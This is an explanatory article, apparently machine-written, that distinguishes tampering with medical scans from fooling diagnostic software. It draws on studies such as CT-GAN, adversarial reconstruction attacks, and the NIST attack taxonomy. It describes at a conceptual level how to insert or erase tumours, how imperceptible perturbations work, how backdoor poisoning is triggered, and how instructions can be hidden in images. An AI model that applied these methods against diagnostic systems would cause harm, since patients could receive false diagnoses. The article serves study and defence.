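# Tampered Medical Images and Fooled Diagnostic Models: Two Kinds of Attack and the Defences Against Each

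## How a scan becomes a diagnosis

Doctors use pictures of the inside of the body to find disease and decide how to treat it. The most familiar kinds are X-rays, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-ray slices. Hospitals now keep these pictures as digital files, and software analyses many of them alongside the radiologist, the doctor who specialises in interpreting images. Because people can alter the files or mislead the software, a diagnosis can be false even when the scanner worked properly and the radiologist made no mistake.

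Suppose a screening CT of a 62-year-old former smoker shows healthy lungs. If an attacker draws an 18-millimetre nodule, a rounded lump, into the file before the radiologist opens it, the radiologist will reasonably report a probable cancer. This is tampering, because the image itself now supports a different finding. The attacker could instead leave the anatomy alone and shift the brightness values across the scan by amounts too small to notice. The radiologist would still see healthy lungs, but the hospital's diagnostic software would return a high probability of cancer. This is model fooling, because only the software is wrong. Either attack can also hide disease, by removing a real tumour from the image or by making the software miss a tumour that is still visible.

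In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between unintended model errors and manipulated diagnostic evidence. Model fooling does not fit neatly into either category, because the model makes the error but someone causes it on purpose.

Both attacks usually presuppose the power to change a file on its way to the reader, or to supply one.

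### From scanner to treatment

*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into nine stages. The first four, which are ordering the exam, pre-approval and billing, scheduling, and setting up the scan, take place before there is any image. When the scan is due, the scanner fetches the patient's name, ID, sex and age and the reason for the exam from the hospital's scheduling system. Before this link existed, operators typed the details by hand and sometimes misspelled them, according to DICOM's *Key Concepts*. IHE's *Scheduled Workflow*, a published specification for connecting hospital systems, is meant to keep those details consistent from registration through to the archive.

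The finished scan goes to the picture archiving and communication system, or PACS. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a network around a central server, which receives scans from the imaging devices, stores them in a database and retrieves them for radiologists to analyse and annotate. The archive can send the scanner confirmation that an image is permanently stored, and the scanner may then safely delete its own copy. The archive may then hold the only copy, in which case nobody can check the received image (the one that reaches the reader) against the authentic image (the one the scanner produced).

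The radiologist retrieves the scan at a viewing station and looks at it on a calibrated monitor, which shows shades of grey that a lookup table derives from the stored numbers. Diagnostic software works on the numbers directly, or on a rescaled version of them. A person and a program can therefore work from different data even when they open the same file, which is partly why a change can affect one and go undetected by the other.

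The software's results usually appear in the same viewer, as marks or measurements laid over the scan. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes that PACS viewers vary in their support for the standard formats for such results, and that some systems still use proprietary overlays or captured images instead.

The radiologist then writes a report, and the physician who ordered the scan acts on it. Mirsky and colleagues point out that if someone has altered the scan between acquisition and reading, both doctors will believe the false finding. The next step depends on the finding. *Lung RADS 2022*, the American College of Radiology's scheme for grading lung screening scans, classes a solid nodule of 15 millimetres or more on a first scan as very suspicious. The 18-millimetre nodule in the example would qualify. The scheme's options include a diagnostic CT, a PET/CT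 scan (which shows how active the tissue is), tissue sampling and referral.

Most of those options produce fresh evidence from the patient's body, so they can expose an invented tumour. A new CT, for example, would show no lump. A tumour erased from the scan would not prompt these tests. Even for invented tumours, the protection is only partial. Mirsky and colleagues argue that doctors often treat on the basis of a scan alone, for instance when a lesion is obvious or needs immediate surgery, and that a negative result on another test does not always rule out a lesion, because some real lesions do not show up on other tests. The patient may also live for weeks with a false cancer diagnosis before anyone repeats the scan.

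### The file that carries the image

Scanners, archives and viewing stations from different makers can work together because they share a standard, Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine (DICOM). In 1983, the American College of Radiology and the US association of electrical manufacturers formed a committee to let devices from different vendors exchange images. The first version of the standard appeared in 1985, and it gained its present name and support for ordinary computer networks in 1993. According to the DICOM Standards Committee's *DICOM PS3.1 2026c* (2026), the standard is now used beyond radiology, in cardiology, pathology, dentistry, ophthalmology, research and veterinary medicine.

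A DICOM file is a list of attributes. Most are short text or numbers, such as the patient's name and ID, and one holds the pixels. The designers put them together so that nobody could separate an image from its patient by accident. A chest X-ray is typically one file. A CT scan is typically many files, one per slice, grouped into a series. The series belongs to a study, which is roughly the exam that the doctor ordered. A CT scan can hold more than 157 million pixels, by Mirsky and colleagues' count, so a radiologist scrolls through it and cannot examine every pixel.

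Keeping pixels and identity in one file guards against mix-ups but not against deliberate tampering, because someone who can rewrite the pixels can leave the patient's name and ID unchanged. The standard gives every image a globally unique identifier and requires a new one whenever the meaning of the content changes, but a forger can keep the old identifier, and a reader can't use it to check the pixels. Digital signatures, which are cryptographic seals over the data, are meant to fill that gap. The standard also lets a hospital make minor changes to the attributes, such as replacing an outside patient ID with its own, so a legitimate file may differ slightly from the one the scanner wrote.

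### Readers outside the hospital

Scans are also used for purposes other than treatment. Insurers may require approval before they pay for an exam, and the images and reports can later support a claim for disability or injury benefits. Mirsky and colleagues list insurance fraud among the motives for tampering and note that it differs in that the forger may be the patient, who alters his or her own record without physical risk to anyone else. Courts use scans as evidence in injury and malpractice cases. Researchers use them to measure whether a drug shrinks tumours, and to train and test diagnostic software. Mirsky and colleagues also list falsifying or sabotaging research as a motive.

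These readers have fewer ways to check a scan than a treating doctor, who can examine the patient and order another. An insurer or a judge may receive the file months later, when a fracture has healed or a tumour has gone, and a researcher working with anonymised scans generally can't trace the patients.

### The software now in use

Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 614 of the 792 authorised from 2023 to 2025. The count covers devices that companies may sell, and Lee and Youn stress that it does not measure what hospitals use. Not all of these products look for disease. In a 2025 report for the Radiological Society of North America, Jennifer Allyn quotes an FDA official who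 also lists tools that measure structures and tools that help to acquire the image.

Most programs that look for disease are classifiers. A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each category chosen by its makers, for example 0.93 for "malignant nodule". It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable weights. Developers train it on images with known diagnoses, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the known answers. The hospital or the maker then picks a threshold, and the software flags any scan that scores above it. The score depends on many pixel values at once, so small changes across the whole image can add up to a large change in the score, even if no single change is noticeable.

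A classifier produces scores, while a generative model produces images. One well-known design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains two neural networks against each other: a generator makes pictures, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, until it no longer reliably can. Diffusion models, a newer design, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Either kind can make a whole image or fill in a missing part of an existing one to match its surroundings. Filling in a missing part this way can add a convincing false nodule to a scan. Generative methods also have ordinary medical uses, so AI-made detail in a medical image does not by itself prove fraud. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, describes viewers that show AI-reconstructed scans side by side with conventional ones.

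The FDA sorts classifiers by what their output is for, and the harm a fooled model could do depends on that purpose. FDA guidance from 2022 describes computer-assisted detection software as marking parts of an image that may be abnormal, such as nodules on a lung CT. Diagnostic software might also give the probability that each nodule is malignant. Under the FDA's *Product Classification*, triage software may identify or prioritise urgent scans for review but may not pass on any other information from its analysis. If a detection tool misses a nodule, a radiologist still sees the scan and may spot it, but a triage tool that wrongly ranks an urgent scan as routine delays the moment when anyone looks at it.

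A radiologist's check protects the patient less when it is brief. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital reported 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first unaided and then, four weeks later, with software that sorted the queue and drafted the reports. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For films that the software had classed as normal, it fell to 12 seconds, which leaves little time to catch a disease the software has missed. The radiologists did not simply accept the software's suggested findings, since they removed at least one in 47 per cent of cases, but they added a finding it had not flagged in only 3 per cent. The study did not measure accuracy, and the radiologists may have been faster the second time partly because they had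 already seen the films.

Vision-language models, the newest kind, take an image and a question in ordinary words ("Is there fluid around the left lung?") and answer in ordinary words. One part of the model converts the image into numbers, and the language part processes these along with the question and composes the answer word by word. Given an instruction instead of a question, these models can also draft a report. The Singapore tool was simpler. It inserted a classifier's findings into a template.

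Regulation still lags behind the technology. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025), a review of 1,016 authorisations, found none that involved a large language model. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Aidoc had won the designation for software that analyses chest X-rays and drafts report text. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from late November, reports the same for a rival product. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit a company to sell the device. In August 2026 the FDA was still asking the public how it should evaluate devices built on generative AI.

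### How to read the scores

Nearly every study of diagnostic software uses the same three numbers, as do studies of software that detects altered images. For example, a hospital might have ten lung scans, four with cancer and six without. A classifier gives the cancer scans scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and gives the healthy ones 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The hospital flags every scan that scores above 0.50.

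Sensitivity is the share of cancers the software flags, here three of four, or 75 per cent. Specificity is the share of healthy scans it does not flag, here five of six, or 83 per cent. Moving the threshold to raise one tends to lower the other. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.28, the software catches all four cancers but also flags two of the six healthy scans, so specificity drops to 67 per cent.

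The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten scans make 24 such pairs, and the cancer scan scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or about 0.88. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1.0 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. A high AUC does not guarantee that the hospital has chosen a good threshold.

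For comparison, Sridharan and colleagues cite an earlier test of their triage system on 20,944 X-rays at the same hospital. The AUCs were 0.91 to 0.92 for the normal, non-urgent and urgent categories, with sensitivities of 82 to 93 per cent and specificities of 91 to 99 per cent. US rules require measures of this kind. Under eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, a maker must show that its product improves users' performance, and the clinician still makes the decision about the patient. The Singapore figures come from routine hospital films, so nobody can infer from them how the software would score a film altered to defeat it.

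## Two kinds of attack, defined and tested on hard cases

A forged nodule and a slight shift in brightness can each leave a healthy smoker with a false cancer diagnosis. We can state the difference between them exactly with a few symbols. Let w be the patient's true condition, x the authentic image and x′ (read "x prime") the received image. For any image, R gives the finding that a competent reader would report from the image alone, without the patient's history or any other test, and f gives the diagnostic model's output. For example, R(x) is the reader's finding on the authentic image, and f(x′) is the model's output on the received one.

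Tampering means that R(x′) ≠ R(x).

Model fooling means that R(x′) = R(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Almost any change to the input changes a classifier's score, so f must stand for the answer the hospital acts on, such as "flagged" or "not flagged". If the threshold is 0.50 and a change to the file raises the score from 0.12 to 0.14, the change has not fooled the model. For software that drafts reports, two texts count as different only if they contain different findings.

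The model may also have been wrong from the start. If the software wrongly flagged the authentic scan and a change to the file happened to correct the error, that correction would count as model fooling under the formula alone. Researchers can avoid this by starting only from images the model gets right, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) do in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

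The table applies the definitions to the smoker, assuming that the authentic scan shows healthy lungs and that the model read it correctly.

| A reader of x′ reports | The model reports | What happened | Is the model right about the picture? | Is the model right about the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no nodule | no nodule | no successful attack | yes | yes |
| no nodule | nodule | model fooling | no | no |
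| nodule | nodule | tampering, and the model's answer follows the picture | yes | no |
| nodule | no nodule | tampering, and the model's answer stays as it was | no | yes |

In the third row, the model works as its makers intended by reporting a nodule that is in the picture, but the patient does not have that nodule. A more accurate model would do no better here, and might do worse, because it would miss fewer forged nodules.

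The same point affects how to read the experiments. Mirsky and colleagues put tumours into lung scans, and a University of Pittsburgh team altered mammograms. Software that reported the forged disease was wrong about the patient but right about the image. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers scored the software against the patient or the image.

In the fourth row, the model gives the right answer about the patient only because it fails to respond to what the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, and they found that protecting a model against small perturbations can make this failure more common. They worked with handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. One of their models was mathematically guaranteed to keep the same answer on 87 per cent of test images if no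 pixel changed by more than 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1). They altered digits within that limit so that people would read them differently. The model's answers then matched the human labels on 60 per cent of the images produced by an automated method and 12 per cent of those altered by hand. A diagnostic model that does not respond to small changes could likewise miss a small nodule, which would protect the smoker with the forged nodule but harm the next patient if theirs is real.

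Tramèr and colleagues did not need w, because a digit is whatever people agree it looks like. But a patient has a condition whether or not the image shows it, so R(x) can differ from w without any interference, for instance when a tumour is too small to appear on the scan. A forged image can also agree with w. For example, someone with a cracked rib that does not show on the X-ray might have a crack drawn in to support an injury claim. This is still tampering because R(x′) ≠ R(x), even though the finding is true.

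### Errors and attacks outside the definitions

Diagnostic software also makes mistakes on images that nobody has touched. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 vision-language models on 200 medical images of seven types, including X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound. Half show rare anatomy, such as an extra finger, two kidneys fused into one, or a heart that points to the right, and each of these has a matching image of ordinary anatomy. The models had to answer simple questions, such as how many kidneys an image shows.

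The models answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly on ordinary anatomy and 28 per cent on rare anatomy. Three medical students scored 91 and 83 per cent respectively. GPT-5, the best model on the rare cases, fell from 80 to 44 per cent. In most of their errors, the models gave the answer that would be right for a typical body. For patients with a single fused kidney, they reported two kidneys in 96 per cent of cases. Within one family of models, going from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on rare anatomy only from 25.0 to 25.9 per cent. Warning the models that rare variants might appear raised the scores of most of those tested this way by 4 to 14 points and lowered one model's score by 6. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe the ones on sale now.

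Mayer and colleagues call their images "natural adversarial" anatomy, adapting a phrase from general computer vision. "Adversarial" is misleading here because there is no adversary. The received image is the authentic one, so x′ = x and neither formula can hold. The problem is an ordinary model error, f(x) ≠ R(x). It needs a different remedy, because a signature would correctly confirm that the file is intact and a forensic detector would correctly find no tampering.

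Changes in image quality are harder to separate from an attack. Hospitals compress files, scanners differ, and patients who move blur the picture. If a radiologist still reports the same finding but the software's output changes, then R(x′) = R(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x), as in model fooling. Besides the formula, the definition must therefore require that somebody made the change in order to cause the error.

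The pixels alone do not always show that purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 that attackers had designed to evade the detector, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of calculating perturbations. A blurred scan could equally be an accident or an attack. The difference may not matter to an engineer who wants the software to cope with blur, but it matters to an insurer investigating a claim.

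Poisoning is an attack, but it takes place earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters some of the images or labels that developers use to train the model. If f* is the resulting model and f is the one that clean data would have produced, f*(x) can differ from f(x) for the same untouched scan x. Checking the scan cannot expose this, because the fault is in the model.

Backdoor poisoning is a hard case because it changes both the model and the image. As Vassilev and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains the model to respond to a particular pattern and later adds that pattern to an input. The scan with the pattern meets the definition of model fooling, since a radiologist's finding stays the same while the poisoned model's answer changes. But a defence that examines only the received image leaves the model corrupted, so the pattern will work on the next scan too.

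### What the attacker may change

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive software by the stage at which they occur and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The attacker may aim to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, or extract private information. Model fooling belongs under wrong outputs, in the class they call evasion, in which the attacker changes an input to a finished model but people still recognise the original category. Knowledge ranges from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's design and training data, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the answers. Studies of diagnostic models often use both terms.

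An attack is also model fooling if instructions hidden in an image mislead a vision-language model but don't change the reader's finding. NIST, however, classifies such attacks as prompt injection, on its separate list for generative systems.

Tampering has no clear place in this scheme because it does not need an AI target. Someone can alter a scan to deceive a radiologist in a hospital that has no diagnostic software. Yet the classification's own examples go beyond its definition of evasion. Among real-world cases, Vassilev and colleagues include more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to get past ID.me, a face recognition service that US states used when paying unemployment benefits. The fraudsters wore masks, submitted deepfakes, or used pictures of other people. A good deepfake might also convince a human clerk, in which case R changes and the attack is closer to tampering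 than to model fooling. The difference matters in practice because making face recognition more resistant to perturbations would not stop someone who submits a genuine photograph of another person.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that security papers on small perturbations rarely described a believable attacker. They argued that a threat model, a description of the attacker a defence has to stop, should set out the attacker's goal and knowledge, whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and above all what the attacker may change. They distinguished five degrees of this freedom, and the right-hand column of the table adds medical counterparts.

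| What limits the attacker | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to tell the altered input from the original | they found no convincing real case | a scan that someone will compare with a stored original |
| The content must survive | an illegal stream of a boxing match, which viewers still want to watch | model fooling, where the anatomy must look the same to a reader |
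| The input must look like a real one | a disguise that does not alarm security guards | a tampered or fabricated scan |
| The input must carry a particular message | spam, which has to deliver its advertisement | a scan that must show one particular injury for a claim |
| Nothing | unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition | an image that only software will ever see |

Much of the research that Gilmer and colleagues criticised used a simpler rule, which capped the size of the change, measured across the pixels, and assumed that any change below the cap left the meaning alone. That rule would sort medical attacks badly. An 18-millimetre nodule takes up roughly 6,200 of the 157 million pixels in a large CT scan, or 0.004 per cent (assuming pixels of 0.7 by 0.7 millimetres and slices 1 millimetre thick), but it makes a healthy scan show a probable cancer. Moving the whole picture sideways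 by one pixel changes nearly every pixel value but doesn't alter any finding. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a measure of distance that always agreed with human judgement would be as hard to build as a classifier that never made a mistake. The definitions of tampering and model fooling therefore refer to a reader's finding and set no limit on the size of the change.

Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether an attacker would bother with perturbations. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. At a checkpoint with a camera and a guard, a disguise that deceives both is more useful than a pair of glasses that deceives only the camera. Similarly, where a radiologist reads every scan, tampering achieves more than model fooling. An attacker may not even need to change anything, and can instead submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which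 Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The models that Mayer and colleagues tested would have failed often enough on rare anatomy for this to work.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, by Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), offers a reply to this argument. They expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they pay. A dishonest provider could then submit someone else's genuine scan, but X-rays, retinal photographs and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch the swap by comparing the image with the patient's earlier ones. A small perturbation of the patient's own scan would pass that check and leave nothing odd for a human auditor to see. Such a provider is a believable attacker with a reason to keep the change small. However, the scenario relied on a prediction about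 insurers, and the paper did not document a case of such fraud. Together, the two arguments suggest that model fooling is mainly a danger where software decides alone or decides first, as triage tools do.

### When the reconstruction software is the target

The definitions are easy to apply to the smoker but harder to apply to other cases, and the hardest arises inside the scanner. MRI measures signals that correspond to frequencies in the image, CT measures how much of the X-ray beam gets through along many lines, and software calculates the image from these measurements. To make scans faster or reduce radiation, hospitals often take fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Many different images then fit the same data, and newer programs use neural networks trained on earlier scans to produce a plausible one.

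Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six such networks in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. They wrote an algorithm that searched for a tiny change to the original picture with the largest possible effect on the reconstruction. For a network that reconstructs heart MRI, they found a change invisible to the eye that produced a false structure, which they judged hard to dismiss as physically impossible. Stronger perturbations distorted the result so badly that a clinician would have rejected it, which makes the weakest perturbation the most worrying. When they added a small heart-shaped mark to a brain image and tested another network, the mark faded from the reconstruction as the perturbation grew. Established methods without neural networks reconstructed the same data well.

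*Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, a 2024 review, notes that the older methods are also sensitive to perturbations designed against them, and that there is no conclusive evidence that neural networks are more sensitive. It adds that such attacks are generally not a major concern because clinical MRI systems are typically closed and require a password.

If the attack did happen, it would count as tampering, because the picture would show false anatomy that a competent reader would report. It resembles model fooling in that a calculated perturbation makes a neural network err, but that network produces the picture and is separate from f, the diagnostic model.

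This verdict is difficult because the authentic image, x, is defined as the one the scanner produced, and here the scanner produced the false one. The definition works only if x means the image that the undisturbed measurements would have yielded, which no one may ever see. The usual defences don't fit the verdict either. A signature that the scanner adds to its finished image would authenticate the false anatomy, while making the reconstruction network more robust, normally a defence against model fooling, would help.

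Reconstruction software can also invent anatomy without an attacker. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) explain why in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. Suppose two brains, one with a small lesion and one without, give measurements that differ by less than the noise. Software that accurately shows the lesion whenever it is there must also show it in some people who do not have it. They prove a general version of this, and an upper limit on the size of the invented detail for software whose images are realistic and fit the measurements.

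They also cite a clinical study of accelerated MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, but 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, meaning features that do not correspond to anything in the body. In two patients the artefacts could have been mistaken for disease in the temporal lobes, but other images from the same exam showed that there were no lesions.

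Random noise can be enough to create a false feature in an image. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) generated 100 random noise patterns and kept the one with the worst effect on a network that Antun and colleagues had also tested. The resulting image contained a false dark area. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a 2025 review, warns that the risk of invented or missing detail rises as scanners take fewer measurements, and that over-smoothing can imitate a sign of prostate cancer.

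A false lesion in a reconstructed scan may come from an attack or an honest error, and the two can look alike. A second reconstruction by a conventional method, or another sequence from the same exam, can show that the lesion is false, but not whether anyone caused it.

### Genuine pictures used falsely

Suppose that someone deliberately files patient B's scan under patient A's name. The pixels are unaltered, so a forensic detector would find no trace of editing, and a diagnostic model would read the scan correctly, as in the third row of the first table. For patient A, however, the authentic image x is A's own scan and the received image x′ is B's. If B has a tumour and A does not, R(x′) ≠ R(x), and the swap is tampering. If a clerk misfiled the scan by accident, it would be an honest error, but the consequences for A would be the same.

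The formula fails if the two scans support the same finding. If A and B both have a nodule in the right lung, then R(x′) = R(x), but a surgeon would still plan the operation from the wrong patient's scan. Counting exact size and position as part of the finding could fix this, but it is simpler to accept that a medical image conveys two things, what the body looks like and whose body it is, and that R covers only the first. Comparing the received image with the patient's earlier ones, as Finlayson and colleagues suggested, checks the second. This comparison is impossible for a patient's first scan, and it would pass an old scan of the right patient presented as new.

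A patient photographing a mole for a dermatologist's software can choose the angle, distance and light, and might keep taking pictures until the software returns "benign". Nobody changes the file after the camera writes it, so x′ = x, and there is no attack under a literal reading of the definitions. That seems wrong, since the patient deliberately caused the error. It makes more sense to compare the photograph with the one a standard procedure would have produced. If a dermatologist would report the same finding from both, the patient has fooled the model. If the chosen angle also hides the suspicious edge from the dermatologist, the patient has tampered with the image by staging it.

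This solution requires a standard procedure. Finlayson and colleagues point out that medical imaging generally has one, with fixed positions and exposures, so a chest X-ray taken from an odd angle would be conspicuous. A phone snapshot has no such reference, and reasonable people could disagree about which photograph counts as x. Gilmer and colleagues found the same problem with disguises, because it makes little sense to talk about a starting point if the guard never saw the undisguised face.

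### Findings on which experts disagree

R has so far had a single value, but competent readers often disagree. Finlayson and colleagues stress that even specialist radiologists disagree on well-defined tasks, and add that an attacker could deliberately choose such cases. If nobody can establish the true diagnosis, an expert review will not expose the manipulation. Software is also likely to be most useful on these borderline scans.

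One remedy is to replace the single reader with a panel. Tramèr and colleagues did this with their digits, counting an image as changed only if more than 70 per cent of the people who labelled it agreed on a new label. Their formal definition also has a "garbage class" for images that nobody can label. The 70 per cent rule may give no answer for a borderline nodule. If five of ten radiologists call the nodule suspicious on the authentic scan, and seven of another ten do so on the received one, neither panel has more than 70 per cent agreement.

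A better rule treats R as the share of readers who report the finding, and counts a change to the image as tampering when that share moves by more than chance would explain. This rule needs many readers. If each radiologist were as likely to say yes as no, two panels of ten looking at the same unaltered scan would differ by two or more votes about half the time. The rule would therefore miss a forger who shifts opinion slightly, unless the panels were far larger than any hospital could assemble for one patient. Slight shifts can matter, too. Under the lung screening scheme, a forger who makes a 14-millimetre solid nodule look like a 15-millimetre one moves it into the most suspicious size class.

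Model fooling is easier to establish in these cases than tampering. If a perturbation that no reader notices switches the software's answer from "benign" to "malignant", then f(x′) ≠ f(x), whichever answer was right. The definition must drop the earlier condition that the model was correct at the start, because no one can say which answer is correct. The switch still proves that somebody could control the answer.

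### Images with no original

Someone can also generate a whole chest X-ray that shows no real patient. There is then no x, so R(x) is undefined and the first formula does not apply. Gilmer and colleagues describe the same situation in spam, where senders design an image from scratch to get past the filter.

In practice, a fabricated image should count as tampering whenever someone presents it as a scan of a patient, whatever it shows. Reader studies, which test whether radiologists can recognise such images, therefore concern the same kind of deception as studies of inserted tumours. But this changes the test for tampering from what a reader would report to where the image came from. A fabricated image of healthy lungs, filed for a person whose lungs are healthy, leads to no false finding. It should still count, because the record would show an examination that never took place, and a doctor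 might later rely on it as a baseline.

Whether an image is a forgery depends on how it is presented as well as what it shows, so the same file can be a teaching aid in one setting and a forgery in another. Baydili and colleagues do not treat synthetic material, such as educational simulations or training data, as misinformation merely because it is synthetic.

The boundary between fabrication and reconstruction is also blurred. A diffusion model can produce a realistic scan from a full set of measurements, a tenth of them, or none. Using none is plainly fabrication, but no point in between marks where reconstruction ends. Iagaru and colleagues take a similar view of hallucinations, whose limits they think depend on what each application can accept.

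### Both attacks in one file

Baydili and colleagues note that different routes to a false diagnosis may coexist, and a single file can carry both attacks. Suppose a file contains a forged nodule and a perturbation that makes the software report nothing, perhaps because two people with different motives had access to it. The reader's finding on the received image differs from the finding on the authentic one, R(x′) ≠ R(x), so the file counts as tampered. Model fooling requires the reader's finding to stay the same, so the perturbation does not count as model fooling in this comparison.

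Comparing the images in steps separates the two attacks. The intermediate image, x₁, has the nodule but not the perturbation. Going from x to x₁ changes the reader's finding, which is tampering. Going from x₁ to x′ changes the model's answer but not the reader's finding, which is model fooling. The file contains both, and each needs its own remedy. An investigator who has only the final file would have to reconstruct x₁, which may exist only on the forger's computer, or not at all if a single program made both changes at once.

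A filter that removes the perturbation but leaves the fake nodule can make matters worse. Before filtering, the radiologist sees the nodule and the software does not, and that disagreement might prompt someone to look again. Once the perturbation is gone, the radiologist and the software would agree on a cancer that the patient does not have.

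## Studies that inserted or removed disease in medical images

In the 2019 study CT-GAN, Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists to read 30 lung scans into which the researchers had inserted cancers and 30 from which they had erased real ones. The radiologists reported the cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the first group and found none in 81 of 90 readings of the second. A screening model, software that looks for lung cancer, reported cancer in all 30 scans with inserted cancers and found none in 26 of the 30 with erased cancers. These counts come from the paper's results table. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had yet shown that software could tamper with a three-dimensional scan realistically and without a human editor.

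Three other teams published similar experiments between 2018 and 2021, using chest X-rays and mammograms (breast X-rays). The teams recruited different kinds of readers and asked them different questions, so the results cannot simply be pooled.

### Forged and erased cancers in lung scans

The radiologists in the CT-GAN study had two, five and seven years of experience. The screening model had won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a $1 million competition in diagnosing lung cancer. All the scans came from a public collection in which radiologists had already marked the nodules. The set contained the 60 altered scans and 20 untouched ones, 10 with cancer and 10 without. The three readers spent about ten minutes on each scan and did not know the experiment's purpose or that anyone had altered the scans. The inserted nodules, one to four per scan, averaged 14.4 millimetres across. Each scan with an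 erased cancer had originally shown at least one nodule of 10 to 16 millimetres.

The table gives the number of scans in which each reader reported cancer.

| Scans | Number | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, no cancer | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untouched, cancer | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cancer inserted | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cancer erased | 30 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

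The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans, so careless reading does not explain the last two rows. They reported inserted cancers about as reliably as real ones (89 of 90 readings against 29 of 30), and so did the model. When the model reported an inserted cancer, it correctly identified what the image showed, but the patient did not have that cancer.

The radiologists agreed that about a third of the inserted cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them called for follow-up. The inserted cancers looked more malignant to the more experienced radiologists. With three readers that pattern could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that experience helped radiologists avoid being fooled. When Mirsky and colleagues asked afterwards whether anything had looked abnormal, one radiologist mentioned some noise near one erased cancer and the other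 two mentioned nothing. Mirsky and colleagues suggest inattentional blindness as an explanation, meaning the tendency to overlook something plain while concentrating on another task.

Some erasures failed, but not all of these failures would have exposed the tampering. In one example, traces of the alteration were mistaken for a hazy kind of cancer that radiologists call ground-glass, so the diagnosis was correct but based on a false sign.

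Next, Mirsky and colleagues told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists had to say which nodules were real, which were fake, and where someone had removed one. They were right about 61 per cent of the nodules they could see and 39 per cent of the places where a nodule might have been removed. Together they correctly identified two removed cancers. They also raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues conclude that a radiologist in that position might choose not to report a suspicion. One of the three noticed a recurring pattern that revealed several insertions.

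The introduction and the results section of the paper give different success rates for these two trials:

| Altered scans that the readers misdiagnosed | Introduction | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer inserted, readers unwarned | 99% | 99.2% |
| Cancer erased, readers unwarned | 94% | 95.8% |
| Cancer inserted, readers warned | 60% | 70% |
| Cancer erased, readers warned | 87% | 90% |

The figures probably differ because the introduction counts only the radiologists, while the results section adds the model as a fourth reader. In the warned trial, three radiologists each read five scans with inserted cancers, which makes 15 readings, and 60 per cent of 15 is nine. If the model accepted all five forgeries, the total becomes 14 of 20, or 70 per cent. Adding the model in the same way changes 13 of 15 (87 per cent) to 18 of 20 (90 per cent), and 89 of 90 to 119 of 120 (99.2 per cent).

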